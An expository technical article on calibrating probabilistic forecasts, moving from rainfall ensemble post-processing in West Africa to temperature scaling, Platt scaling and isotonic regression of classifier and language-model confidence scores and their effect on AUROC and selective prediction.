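The raw chance of rain is the share of ensemble members that predict more than 0.2 mm. At the Guinea Coast this share was nearly always close to 100%, so it hardly distinguished one day from another. Suppose every member predicts rain on two days, averaging 1 mm on the first and 15 mm on the second. The raw probability is 100% on both days, but EMOS also uses the predicted amounts and their spread, so it can give the second day a higher chance of rain.

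The corrected forecasts therefore used information already in the ensemble but missing from that one probability. Daily refitting can add a little more information, because the training window reflects how often it has rained recently. Even so, the corrected forecasts rarely gave a chance of rain above 70%, and their resolution was similar to climatology's.

In the Sahel, the forecasts had a slightly higher AUROC than climatology but not a better Brier score. Most likely, some remaining miscalibration cancelled a very small advantage in discrimination, although the published AUROC values cover only the 2014 season and the Brier scores cover all eight seasons.

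### How a nearly calibrated forecast loses to climatology

Errors in the fitted numbers can make a recalibrated forecast score worse than climatology. Suppose an ensemble contains no information about rain and the true chance is 30% every day. The ideal correction would always give 30%. A forecaster who estimates this figure from 50 independent past cases will typically miss by about 6 percentage points, which adds 0.21 ÷ 50 = 0.0042 to the expected Brier score. Climatology estimated from 150 past cases also has some error, but it adds only 0.0014. To tie with climatology, the ensemble would need enough information to lower its expected score by the difference of 0.0028.

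That difference is small, but so were the possible gains in Africa. EMOS also estimates several coefficients rather than one frequency, and its training cases are not independent, since a single storm system can cross many gauges in a day. In the East Sahel, which had the fewest gauges, a 20-day window contained roughly 360 pairs of forecasts and observations, compared with about 1,400 at the Guinea Coast. EMOS's rainfall amount forecasts did worst against climatology in the East Sahel, as one would expect if errors in the coefficients made the forecasts worse.

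They cannot be the whole explanation. Vogel and colleagues got much the same results with any window from 20 to 50 days, and Bayesian model averaging did not fall behind climatology in the East Sahel despite using the same training data.

A calibrated forecast can also score worse than climatology because climatology gives different probabilities for different places and dates. A calibrated forecast is guaranteed only to match or beat a single overall base rate. At Niamey in Niger, the climatological chance of rain rises from about 50% in early July to 67% in mid-August, then falls to 30% by the end of September. A forecast based on these probabilities has some resolution without using any information about today's weather.

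Suppose a town has a 50% chance of rain on half the days of the year and a 10% chance on the other half, depending on the season. The table compares three calibrated forecasts for this town.

| Forecast | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0.21 |
| A calibrated ensemble | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Climatology by season | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The ensemble is about 10% better than the constant forecast but 12% worse than the seasonal climatology. It has no calibration error, so a perfect recalibration would not change its score.

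The choice of reference can therefore create the appearance of skill. If a study pools wet and dry places and compares forecasts with one overall frequency, a forecast gets credit merely for giving higher probabilities in wetter places. Vogel and colleagues, who cite a 2006 paper by Hamill and Juras on this problem, avoid it by computing climatology separately for each gauge and date.

EMOS, by contrast, used the same coefficients for every gauge in a region. This might have put it at a disadvantage, but the results were very similar when the researchers fitted the coefficients separately at each gauge, with a longer training period.

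The main problem was probably that the ensembles contained little useful information about where and when it would rain. The forecasts missed many storms or made them far too weak, while in other cases nearly all the members predicted rain that never came. Vogel and colleagues suspect that the cause is how global models handle convection, the rising of warm, moist air that produces thunderstorms. These models' grid boxes are too large to simulate individual storms, so the models use a simplified formula for the storms' combined effect. In the Sahel, much of the rain comes from long, organised lines of storms, which such formulas reproduce poorly.

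### Better forecasts from other information

Later work showed that rain in the region was more predictable a day ahead than the poor ensemble forecasts suggested. In 2021, members of the same research group introduced a logistic regression that predicts rain from satellite estimates of the previous two days' rainfall instead of the ensemble. It uses the same S-shaped curve as Platt scaling, but its inputs are new observations rather than an existing forecast.

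For each location, the researchers searched the historical record for the places where earlier rainfall was most strongly related to rain at that location. The method works because storms over West Africa tend to travel westward with atmospheric disturbances called African easterly waves. For Niamey, the most informative place one day earlier is about 900 km to the east. The chance of rain at Niamey from July to September is 50% on average, but 71% after heavy rain at the eastern location and 42% after a dry day there. The chance is 81% when the most informative locations for one and two days earlier both had heavy rain on those days.

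Averaged across the region, the regression's Brier score was about 6% better than climatology's. Its probabilities were about as reliable as climatology's and varied more from day to day. The regression did worse than EMOS in the northern Sahel and the southern Sahara, where influences from outside the tropics matter more and weather models represent them better.

In *Physics-based vs. data-driven 24-hour probabilistic forecasts of precipitation*, Walz, Knippertz and colleagues (2024) used a neural network to predict a single rainfall amount for each grid box from maps of recent rainfall and atmospheric conditions. A second method, EasyUQ, then turns that amount into a probability distribution by learning from past pairs of predictions and outcomes, assuming that a higher prediction never implies less rain. The researchers tested it on 2011 to 2019, training only on earlier years.

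In the peak monsoon season, from July to September, the network's Brier score for whether it would rain was up to 40% better than that of a monthly climatology, depending on location, and its CRPS for rainfall amount was up to 30% better. Splitting the scores into miscalibration and discrimination showed that the advantage came from discrimination, which was much better than in the corrected ECMWF forecasts, while calibration was about the same.

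Walz and colleagues also recalibrated ECMWF's forecast chance of rain by isotonic regression, using several years of data at each grid point. This removed the severe errors along the Guinea Coast. But the recalibrated forecasts remained slightly worse than climatology in much of a belt from Nigeria to South Sudan, and the correction reduced skill around some highlands in the far west and in Ethiopia. Even with a longer training record, recalibrated forecasts were not guaranteed to match climatology on new data.

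Adding the physics-based forecast to the network only slightly improved its predictions of whether it would rain, and improved its predictions of the amount somewhat more. Walz and colleagues conclude that conditions just before the forecast period matter much more than the weather model's prediction of how they will develop. Their satellite and atmospheric data are not available in real time, so an operational version would need faster substitutes. They had not yet tested the faster satellite product.

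### Where the same correction produces skill

EMOS does better in many other parts of the tropics. In *Skill of Global Raw and Postprocessed Ensemble Predictions of Rainfall in the Tropics*, Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues (2020) compared ECMWF forecasts with satellite estimates between 30° south and 30° north for 2009 to 2017. They trained EMOS on data from the previous 500 days at each location and its neighbours. The table shows the percentage of land grid boxes where one-day rain-or-no-rain forecasts beat climatology.

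| Region | Raw ensemble | EMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Arid Australia | 98% | 100% |
| Tropical Americas | 44% | 93% |
| Tropical Asia | 30% | 87% |
| Tropical Africa | 24% | 74% |
| Mountain climates | 0% | 39% |
| All tropical land | 49% | 87% |

Tropical Asia and tropical Africa had similarly poor raw forecasts. In Asia, the raw forecasts contained useful information despite their bias and overconfidence, and correcting them with EMOS produced moderate skill. In tropical Africa, EMOS also raised skill above zero in most grid boxes, but in many of them only slightly. The percentages count any improvement, however small, and the 2020 study describes the corrected forecasts for tropical Africa as hardly better than climatology.

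### AI weather models

Newer AI weather models learn from past weather data instead of solving physical equations. Forecasters still correct the models' output statistically. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) includes the bell-curve and rainfall versions of EMOS.

*Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct update on Africa. It compares ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with three AI models from Google DeepMind (GraphCast, GenCast and FGN) and checks the forecasts against three satellite-based rainfall datasets. The study recalibrated all four systems with the same form of isotonic regression, which produces a full distribution. It held out two years of data at a time for testing, so that no forecast was scored on the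 cases used to recalibrate it.

In wet areas, the recalibrated forecasts, including those from the physics-based model, beat climatology several days ahead in most seasons. FGN and GraphCast had a median advantage of about 5% in CRPS over the physics-based model. The AI models did better mainly in wet areas. Their advantage largely disappeared above 2,000 metres, probably because the physics-based model has a finer grid.

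All the models did worst from June to September, the main rainy season in West Africa. The physics-based model lost its advantage over climatology in forecasts five to seven days ahead. The AI models lost theirs at seven days when measured against two of the rainfall datasets, but kept it when measured against the third.

The choice of dataset also affected whether the models beat climatology. When Nath and colleagues used the CHIRPS dataset, every model except GraphCast did worse than climatology averaged over the whole continent and year, even after recalibration. Most of the shortfall came from dry areas, where CHIRPS records zero rain wherever the long-run average is zero. GraphCast predicts completely dry days more readily than the other models, so its apparent advantage may partly reflect this quirk of the dataset.

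## What a recalibration formula can and cannot change

A recalibration formula whose only input is the confidence score can correct the probabilities, but it cannot add information about which answers are wrong. At the Guinea Coast, correcting the rain forecasts improved discrimination because EMOS also used the predicted amounts of rain and their spread. The user of a language model often has only a confidence score for each answer.

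### Four common formulas

Temperature scaling works on the logits of all the options a model chooses among. With K options and logits z₁ to z_K, it divides every logit by a positive number T, the temperature, before converting the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) ÷ [exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

The confidence score is the largest of these probabilities. A temperature above one lowers it, and a temperature below one raises it. Changing the temperature doesn't change which option has the largest logit, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same.

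Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed the method for neural networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). A developer fits T on labelled cases from outside the training data by finding the value that minimises the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct option. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, minimised ECE instead and got very similar temperatures. Their temperatures ranged from 1.02 to 1.80 for six combinations of image classifier and dataset, so the raw scores were overconfident in all six.

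Platt scaling uses a slope a and an intercept b:

new score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a·x + b)))

Here x is the raw score s or some function of it, such as its log odds, ln(s/(1 − s)). The developer fits a and b by maximum likelihood, using only whether each past answer was right. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) applies the same yes-or-no question, "Is the prediction correct?", to other recalibration methods for models with many options, including temperature scaling, and finds that this improves the methods considerably.

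Isotonic regression chooses the non-decreasing function f that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − f(sᵢ))²

where yᵢ is 1 if answer i was correct and 0 otherwise. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm from the CORP method finds this function.

Histogram binning divides the confidence scale into bins and replaces every score with the record of its bin:

new score = correct answers in the bin ÷ all answers in the bin

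The developer chooses the bins, and the fitting consists of counting.

In the earlier example, 800 answers had a score of 0.95 and 76% of them were correct. Another 200 had a score of 0.60 and 46% of them were correct. The four methods turn these scores into the following values.

| Method | Fitted values | 0.95 becomes | 0.60 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | T = 2.6 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
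| Platt scaling on log odds | a = 0.52, b = −0.37 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Isotonic regression | two steps | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Histogram binning, ten bins | two occupied bins | 0.76 | 0.46 |

Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, so it cannot correct both scores. It fits the larger group well but leaves the smaller group's score 8 percentage points too high.

A formula with more adjustable numbers can perform worse because it can fit accidents in the data. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which replaces each logit with a weighted combination of all of them. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, this requires about 10,000 fitted numbers. Matrix scaling increased the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin for all five networks they tested, while temperature scaling reduced it for all five. According to the textbook *Trustworthy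 Machine Learning* (2023), temperature scaling lowered these networks' ECE from 5–17% to 1–2%.

### Why temperature cannot take a single score below 0.5

If a model only states a confidence s, there are no separate logits to divide. A developer can still apply temperature scaling by treating the answer as having two possible outcomes, right with probability s and wrong with probability 1 − s. The difference between the two logits is then the log odds, ln(s/(1 − s)). Dividing it by T and converting back to a probability gives

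new score = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − s)/s)^(1/T))

For a score of 0.95, (1 − s)/s is about 0.053. At T = 3 the formula takes the cube root, which is 0.375, and the new score is 1 ÷ 1.375, or about 0.73. At T = 10 the new score is about 0.57.

A score s above 0.5 stays above 0.5 however high the temperature. The ratio (1 − s)/s is less than one, and so is every positive power of it, so the denominator is less than two. By the same reasoning, no temperature can raise a score of 0.4 above 0.5.

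This is a serious limit when most of a model's confident answers are wrong. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, only 28% of the answers were correct. If a model stated 0.95 for all of them, even an extremely high temperature would lower its confidence only to about 0.50, which is 22 percentage points too high. Platt scaling has no such floor because its intercept shifts all the log odds by the same amount. For example, a slope of 1/3 and an intercept of −1.93 would turn 0.95 into 0.28.

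Temperature scaling can lower a confidence score further when the model chooses among more options and the developer has the logits for all of them. Raising the temperature brings the options' probabilities closer to equal, so the confidence score on a four-option question can fall almost to 0.25.

### Why an increasing formula leaves AUROC unchanged

A function is strictly increasing if a higher input always gives a higher output. Temperature scaling of a single score and Platt scaling with a positive slope are both strictly increasing. Such functions cannot change AUROC, which depends only on which answer scores higher in each pair of one correct and one incorrect answer.

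If a correct answer has a higher score than an incorrect one, it still does after a strictly increasing formula f is applied to both scores. Likewise, a lower score stays lower and tied scores stay tied. AUROC depends only on these comparisons between correct and incorrect answers, so it doesn't change.

A similar argument applies to selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence score reaches a threshold. A score s is at or above a threshold t exactly when the recalibrated score f(s) is at or above f(t). The sets of answers that a threshold can accept are therefore the same before and after recalibration.

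However, the threshold has to be adjusted when the scores are recalibrated. A system that accepts answers at 0.8 or above would accept 800 of the 1,000 answers in the example before recalibration and none of them afterwards. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would make it accept the same 800 answers again, including the same 192 mistakes.

### The limit for every function of the score

Recalibration formulas that are not strictly increasing can change the order of the answers, but any formula applied to the score can only relabel or merge groups of answers that have the same score. If the formula gives different values to different scores, the true share of correct answers in each group stays the same. If it gives two scores the same value, it merges their groups, and the merged group's share correct is a weighted average of the two.

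Murphy's resolution is the variance of these shares across all the answers. By the rule of statistics used earlier to derive his equation,

resolution after f = resolution before f − average variance of r(s) within the merged groups

A variance cannot be negative, so no function of the score can increase resolution. The general principle is the data-processing inequality from information theory, under which processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else.

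AUROC is different because it depends on the order of the scores as well as the information in them. If answers at 0.7 are right less often than answers at 0.5, the scores contain useful information in the wrong order, and a function that swaps them will raise AUROC. Sorting the answers by r(s) gives the best possible order. A result that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 implies that no other rule based on the same score can reject more wrong answers while rejecting the same number of right ones. If r(s) already rises with s, the raw scores are in the best order and recalibration cannot raise AUROC.

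Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 answers a confidence score of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5. It is right on 360 of the 400 answers scored 0.9, 120 of the 300 scored 0.7, and 180 of the 300 scored 0.5.

| | The three scores | AUROC | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.674 | 0.0444 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.0384 |
| After histogram binning, one bin per score | 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.754 | 0.0444 |

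Histogram binning puts the two lower groups in the right order, which raises AUROC without changing resolution. Isotonic regression gives both groups the same score, which raises AUROC by less and lowers resolution, because the scores no longer separate answers that are right 40% of the time from those that are right 60% of the time.

These gains carry over to new answers only if the reversal is real. With few labelled cases, the answers at 0.7 may have been correct less often by chance, and a formula that swaps the groups would then make the ranking of new answers worse.

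### Ties and reversals

Ties usually reduce discrimination when they merge groups that the raw scores ranked correctly. In the earlier example, histogram binning with two equal-width bins would put both scores, 0.95 and 0.60, in the bin from 0.5 to 1. It would replace both with 0.70, and AUROC would drop from 0.614 to 0.5.

Isotonic regression is safer on the cases used to fit it, since it merges two groups only when the one with higher confidence was correct no more often than the other. But it gives all the cases in a merged group the same score, which can still remove useful distinctions in new data. Rounding has a similar effect. A system that displays confidence to the nearest 10% shows both 0.86 and 0.94 as 90%.

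*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes isotonic regression and histogram binning as order-preserving and concludes that neither changes which answers are accepted. That is too strong, because either can create ties and histogram binning can also reverse the order of neighbouring groups. The paper itself warns that answers tied by binning end up in an effectively random order, and it suggests keeping more decimal places or adding tiny random noise to break ties. The noise lets a system accept an exact number of answers, but it does not improve AUROC on average, since a random order gets half the tied pairs right.

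Rabanser and Papernot also advise against vector and Dirichlet scaling, which adjust the logits of different options differently and so can reorder answers, but do not necessarily improve their order. They cite *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* as evidence that these methods and histogram binning consistently lower AUROC. This reverses the advice in Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which listed vector scaling, Dirichlet scaling and a form of binning among ways to improve the order.

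A Platt slope below zero reverses the order of the scores, which turns an AUROC of 0.614 into 0.386. The reversal is an improvement if the model is less accurate when it gives higher scores, but a small sample can also produce a negative slope by chance. Suppose a developer fits Platt scaling to only 20 answers from the earlier example, 16 with a score of 0.95 and four with 0.60. There is about a 12% chance that the four low-scoring answers will have the higher share correct, which makes the fitted slope negative. The developer can prevent this by requiring a positive slope, or make it less likely by collecting more cases.

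### Separate formulas for separate groups

A developer might fit one formula for trivia questions and another for questions about obscure dates. Even if both formulas are strictly increasing, using them together can change the order of the answers when the two groups are pooled. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 to 500 trivia answers, 450 of them correct, and to 500 answers about dates, 250 of them correct. Recalibrating each group separately changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.5, which raises the pooled AUROC from 0.5 to 0.738.

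The limit still holds for functions of the score alone, but this formula also uses the topic. The improvement comes entirely from the difference between the two topics' base rates. Someone who asks only about dates would still see the same score on every answer, which wouldn't help them find the 250 mistakes. Pooling rain forecasts from wet and dry places creates the same appearance of skill.

### Temperature scaling with three or more options

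With three or more options, temperature scaling can change which of two answers has the higher confidence score. Rabanser and Papernot give an example of two questions with three options each, where the logits are (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3).

| | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Second question | 0.512 | 0.428 |

At T = 1, a system that could answer only one question would choose the first. At T = 3, it would choose the second. The reason is easier to see when the formula uses dⱼ, the leading option's advantage over option j:

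confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + Σ exp(−dⱼ/T))

The sum covers every option except the leading one. At a low temperature, the closest rival dominates the sum, so confidence depends mainly on the lead over second place. The first question then gets the higher confidence, because its lead is 1 rather than 0.1. At a high temperature, all the rivals matter, and the order of the questions by confidence depends on how far the leading option is above the average logit. The second question then gets the higher confidence, because one option far behind lowers its average. With only two options, there is only one rival, so changing the temperature cannot change the order.

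Such a swap requires only that the two confidence scores cross somewhere between T = 1 and the fitted temperature. In the example they cross at about 1.72, within the range of temperatures that Dabah and Tirer found in practice. Rabanser and Papernot argue that swaps affect a vanishingly small share of cases because the two scores are equal only at isolated temperatures, but that reasoning shows that exact ties at the fitted temperature are rare, not that swaps are. Experiments are needed to determine how often swaps occur and whether they help.

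In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) treat this sensitivity to the scale of the logits as a weakness of common confidence scores and propose scores based on the margins between logits. Dividing all the logits by the same temperature scales every margin by the same factor, so these scores keep their order.

Changing the temperature can also affect methods that use the whole set of probabilities. Conformal prediction, for example, returns a set of candidate answers that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Dabah and Tirer tested an adaptive version on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet50 network. After temperature scaling, the average set grew from 5.3 to 9.1 categories. The sets still contained the correct category about 90% of the time, and this rate varied less between categories.

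### The distance from a perfect order

Rabanser and Papernot measure discrimination by comparing a model with one that accepts all its correct answers before any incorrect ones. Coverage is the share of answers the model accepts. In the example with 700 correct answers out of 1,000, this perfect order would give 100% accuracy at any coverage up to 70%. At 80% coverage, the best possible accuracy would be 700 ÷ 800, or 87.5%. The model's accuracy on its 800 high-scoring answers is 76%, so the gap is 11.5 percentage points. Recalibration with an increasing formula doesn't change this gap.

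They give an upper bound on the gap with five terms:

- Noise covers mistakes that even the best possible classifier would make, because the input does not determine the answer.
- Approximation error covers the additional mistakes that a better classifier would avoid.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. It compares the average true chance of being correct among the best cases with the average among those the system accepts.
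- Sampling error comes from the limited size of the test set and shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of cases.
- The last term covers imperfect training and differences between the test data and the data in use.

The bound is a useful checklist, but it does not show how much of a gap comes from poor ranking. Its first two terms add up to the error rate among the accepted answers. The gap can never exceed that error rate, since no order can give more than 100% accuracy, so the bound would hold without the ranking term. This argument uses the paper's verbal description of approximation error, because the printed formula would count a certain and correct prediction of the label 0 as an error. The conclusion about recalibration follows from the order of the scores and does not depend on the bound.

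The experiments on CIFAR-100 compare raw scores, temperature scaling and deep ensembles. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several independently trained networks, here five. The table's figures come from *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, and the gap is the average over all levels of coverage.

| Network | Measure | Raw scores | Temperature scaling | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
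| Small convolutional network | Gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.030 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but about 1% of the gap. The ensemble reduced the gap by about a quarter, although its ECE was higher than temperature scaling's. A developer who chose between them by ECE would again pick temperature scaling, whose scores are worse for finding mistakes.

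The comparison does not isolate the effect on confidence scores, because averaging five networks can also change the answers. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, point to evidence that ensembles may just be more accurate models, with no special advantage in estimating uncertainty. An ensemble also takes several times as much computation per answer as a single network.

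In another test, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network to predict a classifier's mistakes from its internal features. On CIFAR-100, the second network's predictions improved substantially during training relative to the classifier's own confidence, with or without temperature scaling. They improved little for the deep ensemble. The classifier's features therefore contained information about its mistakes that was missing from its confidence score, and rescaling the score did not recover it.

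A preliminary test also covered Gemma 3, a family of open language models from Google, using multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. The confidence score was the probability of the first answer token. For the 4-billion-parameter model, temperature scaling lowered ECE but did not reduce the gap. An ensemble of five lightly fine-tuned copies reduced both. The raw gap was also smaller for the 12-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter model (0.082 versus 0.107 on MMLU).

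The difficulty of the questions mattered much more. The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the MMLU questions and 0.316 on the quarter that Rabanser and Papernot classed as noisiest. Reordering may not be able to remove some of that difference, because right answers are hard to tell from wrong ones when a question has no clear answer.

### When changing the temperature improves the order

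Earlier work had found larger effects from temperature scaling. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared 523 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Temperature scaling greatly improved the models with the worst uncertainty estimates and brought them closer to the best. The models whose AUROC rose tended to have a fitted temperature below one, which gives more weight to the top answer's lead over the second. Models that improved in AUROC did not necessarily improve in ECE, or vice versa.

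Cattelan and Silva note that, in the same study, temperature scaling fitted by maximum likelihood made selective prediction worse for some models. Liang and colleagues cite 2022 work by Zhu and colleagues, who found that recent calibration methods could do the same. These results are compatible with the invariance proof, because the classifiers choose among many options and some calibration methods change more than the scale of one score.

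Cattelan and Silva attributed part of the problem to what the temperature, T, is chosen to optimise. The value that gives the best probabilities may not be the one that best ranks right answers above wrong ones. They proposed keeping the same formula but choosing T to minimise the area under the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted answers against the share of answers accepted.

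They then compared many ways of computing confidence from the logits of 84 ImageNet classifiers. One of the best subtracts the average logit from every logit and divides the largest result by a measure of the overall size of the results:

confidence = (largest logit − average logit) ÷ (Σ |zₖ − average logit|^p)^(1/p)

The developer chooses p by testing several values on labelled data. Unlike temperature scaling, this method divides each picture's logits by a different number, so it can change the order of the pictures by confidence much more.

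The most striking case was EfficientNet-V2-XL, a very accurate classifier with poor confidence scores. With the raw scores, the error rate on accepted answers never fell below 5%, however few the system accepted, and at low coverage it rose as the system accepted fewer. After Cattelan and Silva adjusted the confidence formula, the system could accept 55% of answers with an error rate of 2%. Across the 84 classifiers, one simple method reduced a normalised version of the area by up to 62%, using no more than one labelled picture per category. After this adjustment, a classifier's accuracy almost entirely determined how well it did at selective prediction.

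Such large gains are possible because the full set of logits contains information that the largest probability leaves out, so someone who sees only a model's stated confidence cannot use this method. A developer who has the logits can choose a formula that orders the answers well, then apply Platt scaling with a positive slope, which improves the probabilities without changing the order.

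## What happens when language-model confidence is recalibrated

In experiments published in 2026, recalibration usually removed most of the calibration error in language models' confidence scores but did not make the scores better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The corrected scores were sometimes no better than giving every answer the same base-rate score. When the questions changed, part of the calibration error often came back.

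### Stated confidence in small models

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, all small enough to run on a laptop. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a collection of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. For each question, the model gave a letter and a whole number for its confidence.

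In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always picked the first option would have scored perfectly. Shen shuffled the options before testing. For each combination of model and task, Shen fitted the formulas on 200 questions and measured the results on the rest, which left 1,271 questions for ARC and 617 for TruthfulQA. The table gives five of the 22 combinations.

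| Model and task | Accuracy | Raw ECE | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Llama3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.089 | 0.036 | 0.468 |
| Gemma3-12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.655 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.629 |

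Gemma3-1B's accuracy was 0.255, about the same as guessing, but its average stated confidence was about 0.94. Temperature scaling cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below it, so the expected calibration error (ECE) could not fall below 0.5 − 0.255 = 0.245. The fitted temperature was 100, the highest allowed, and the ECE was still 0.262. Seven other combinations hit the same limit. Platt scaling, which has no such limit, reduced the ECE to 0.030.

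Platt scaling improved calibration in every combination but one, although Shen writes that it improved all of them. In the exception, Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, the raw scores were already well calibrated, and all the formulas made them slightly worse.

Confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones poorly throughout. All 22 Platt slopes were positive, so Platt scaling did not change the AUROC values. They average 0.54, and for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters they lie between 0.48 and 0.53. After Platt scaling, a user of Gemma3-1B would know that only about a quarter of its answers were right, but would be almost unable to tell which ones they were.

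More accurate models were not always better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of the ARC questions right, but its AUROC was only 0.509, which is close to chance. Every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both tasks. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy came closer to this high confidence.

Isotonic regression reached a similar ECE to Platt scaling, but it merged an average of 20 distinct scores into about five. In the worst cases it merged them all into one score, which is only an estimate of the base rate.

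### Letting a model answer only when its error rate is acceptable

Shen then tested selective prediction with a guarantee. Questions below the confidence threshold go to a person. The aim is to keep the error rate among accepted answers below a set limit, with 95% confidence. The procedure uses the same 200 questions as the recalibration:

1. Treat each distinct confidence score as a possible threshold.
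2. For each threshold, count the accepted answers and the mistakes among them.
3. From these counts, calculate an upper bound on the true error rate with the Clopper–Pearson method. This is the highest error rate at which so few mistakes would still have a small, fixed chance of occurring. That chance is 5% divided by the number of possible thresholds, because trying many thresholds makes a lucky result more likely.
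4. Choose the lowest threshold whose upper bound is within the limit. If there is none, refer every question to a person.

With a limit of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations passed.

| Model and task | Questions answered | Error rate on all questions | Error rate on accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 21.5% | 14.2% |

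Qwen2.5-14B passed on ARC because it made few mistakes, and the threshold removed almost nothing. On TruthfulQA, the threshold lowered the model's error rate by a third, but the system referred about 348 of the 617 questions to a person, even though the model had answered roughly 73% of them correctly.

No combination passed with a 10% limit, partly because 200 questions are too few. With 20 possible thresholds, a model that kept all 200 answers could make at most 8 mistakes, an error rate of 4%, and still pass. With a 20% limit, it could make at most 24. Gemma3-12B's error rate on the ARC test questions was 10.8%, or about 22 mistakes in a typical sample of 200, so a slightly unlucky sample would make it fail even the 20% limit. A higher threshold would hardly reduce its error rate, because its AUROC of 0.509 is close to chance. The guarantee also assumes that future questions resemble the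 200 used to set the threshold.

### One correction applied to five confidence scores

Stated confidence may be a poor starting point for recalibration. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared it with other scores on a single task. An activation oracle is a language model that takes in another model's internal activations and answers questions about them in words. The researchers used models that give hints about a secret word without ever writing it, and asked the oracle to name the word. They tested four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters, using 20 secret words and 6,000 questions for each oracle.

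The table gives results for the oracle built on Qwen3.6-27B. For the ECE columns, the researchers fitted Platt scaling on a random half of the data and tested it on the other half.

| Confidence score | Raw ECE | ECE after Platt scaling | Raw AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.744 | 0.017 | 0.404 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.073 | 0.041 | 0.778 |
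| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.138 | 0.030 | 0.835 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.152 | 0.027 | 0.851 |
| Forced choice among the 20 words | 0.090 | 0.024 | 0.936 |

After recalibration, the written confidence number had the lowest ECE, mostly because recalibration moved the scores close to the base rate. It was also by far the worst at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was below 0.5 because the number tended to be higher when the answer was wrong, and even a Platt formula with a negative slope could raise the AUROC only to 0.596.

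The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" as its confidence for almost every answer, so its AUROC was 0.500. Platt scaling lowered the ECE from 0.789 to 0.013 by replacing 100% with about 22%, the share of its answers that were correct.

A recalibrated score can be very useful when the raw score already discriminates well, as it does with forced choice. In this method, the oracle assigns a probability to each of the 20 possible words, and the researchers take the most probable word as the answer and its share of the total probability as the confidence. The AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 for all four oracles, and the most confident half of the answers was right at least 90% of the time. Before recalibration, the Brier scores were 52% to 62% better than a constant base rate would get. Platt scaling then reduced the ECE to between 0.012 and 0.024.

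Forced choice works only if someone can list the possible answers in advance. It also changes the answers. For Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 53% with forced choice and 23% when the oracle wrote freely, so the AUROC values are for confidence scores on different sets of answers.

### Token probabilities in larger models

Kumaran and colleagues report another high AUROC, for GPT-4o, which answered 63.7% of their four-option factual questions correctly. With a fitted temperature of 4.1, its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90. If both figures describe confidence in the chosen answer, the probabilities would be well calibrated and could also be used to find most mistakes.

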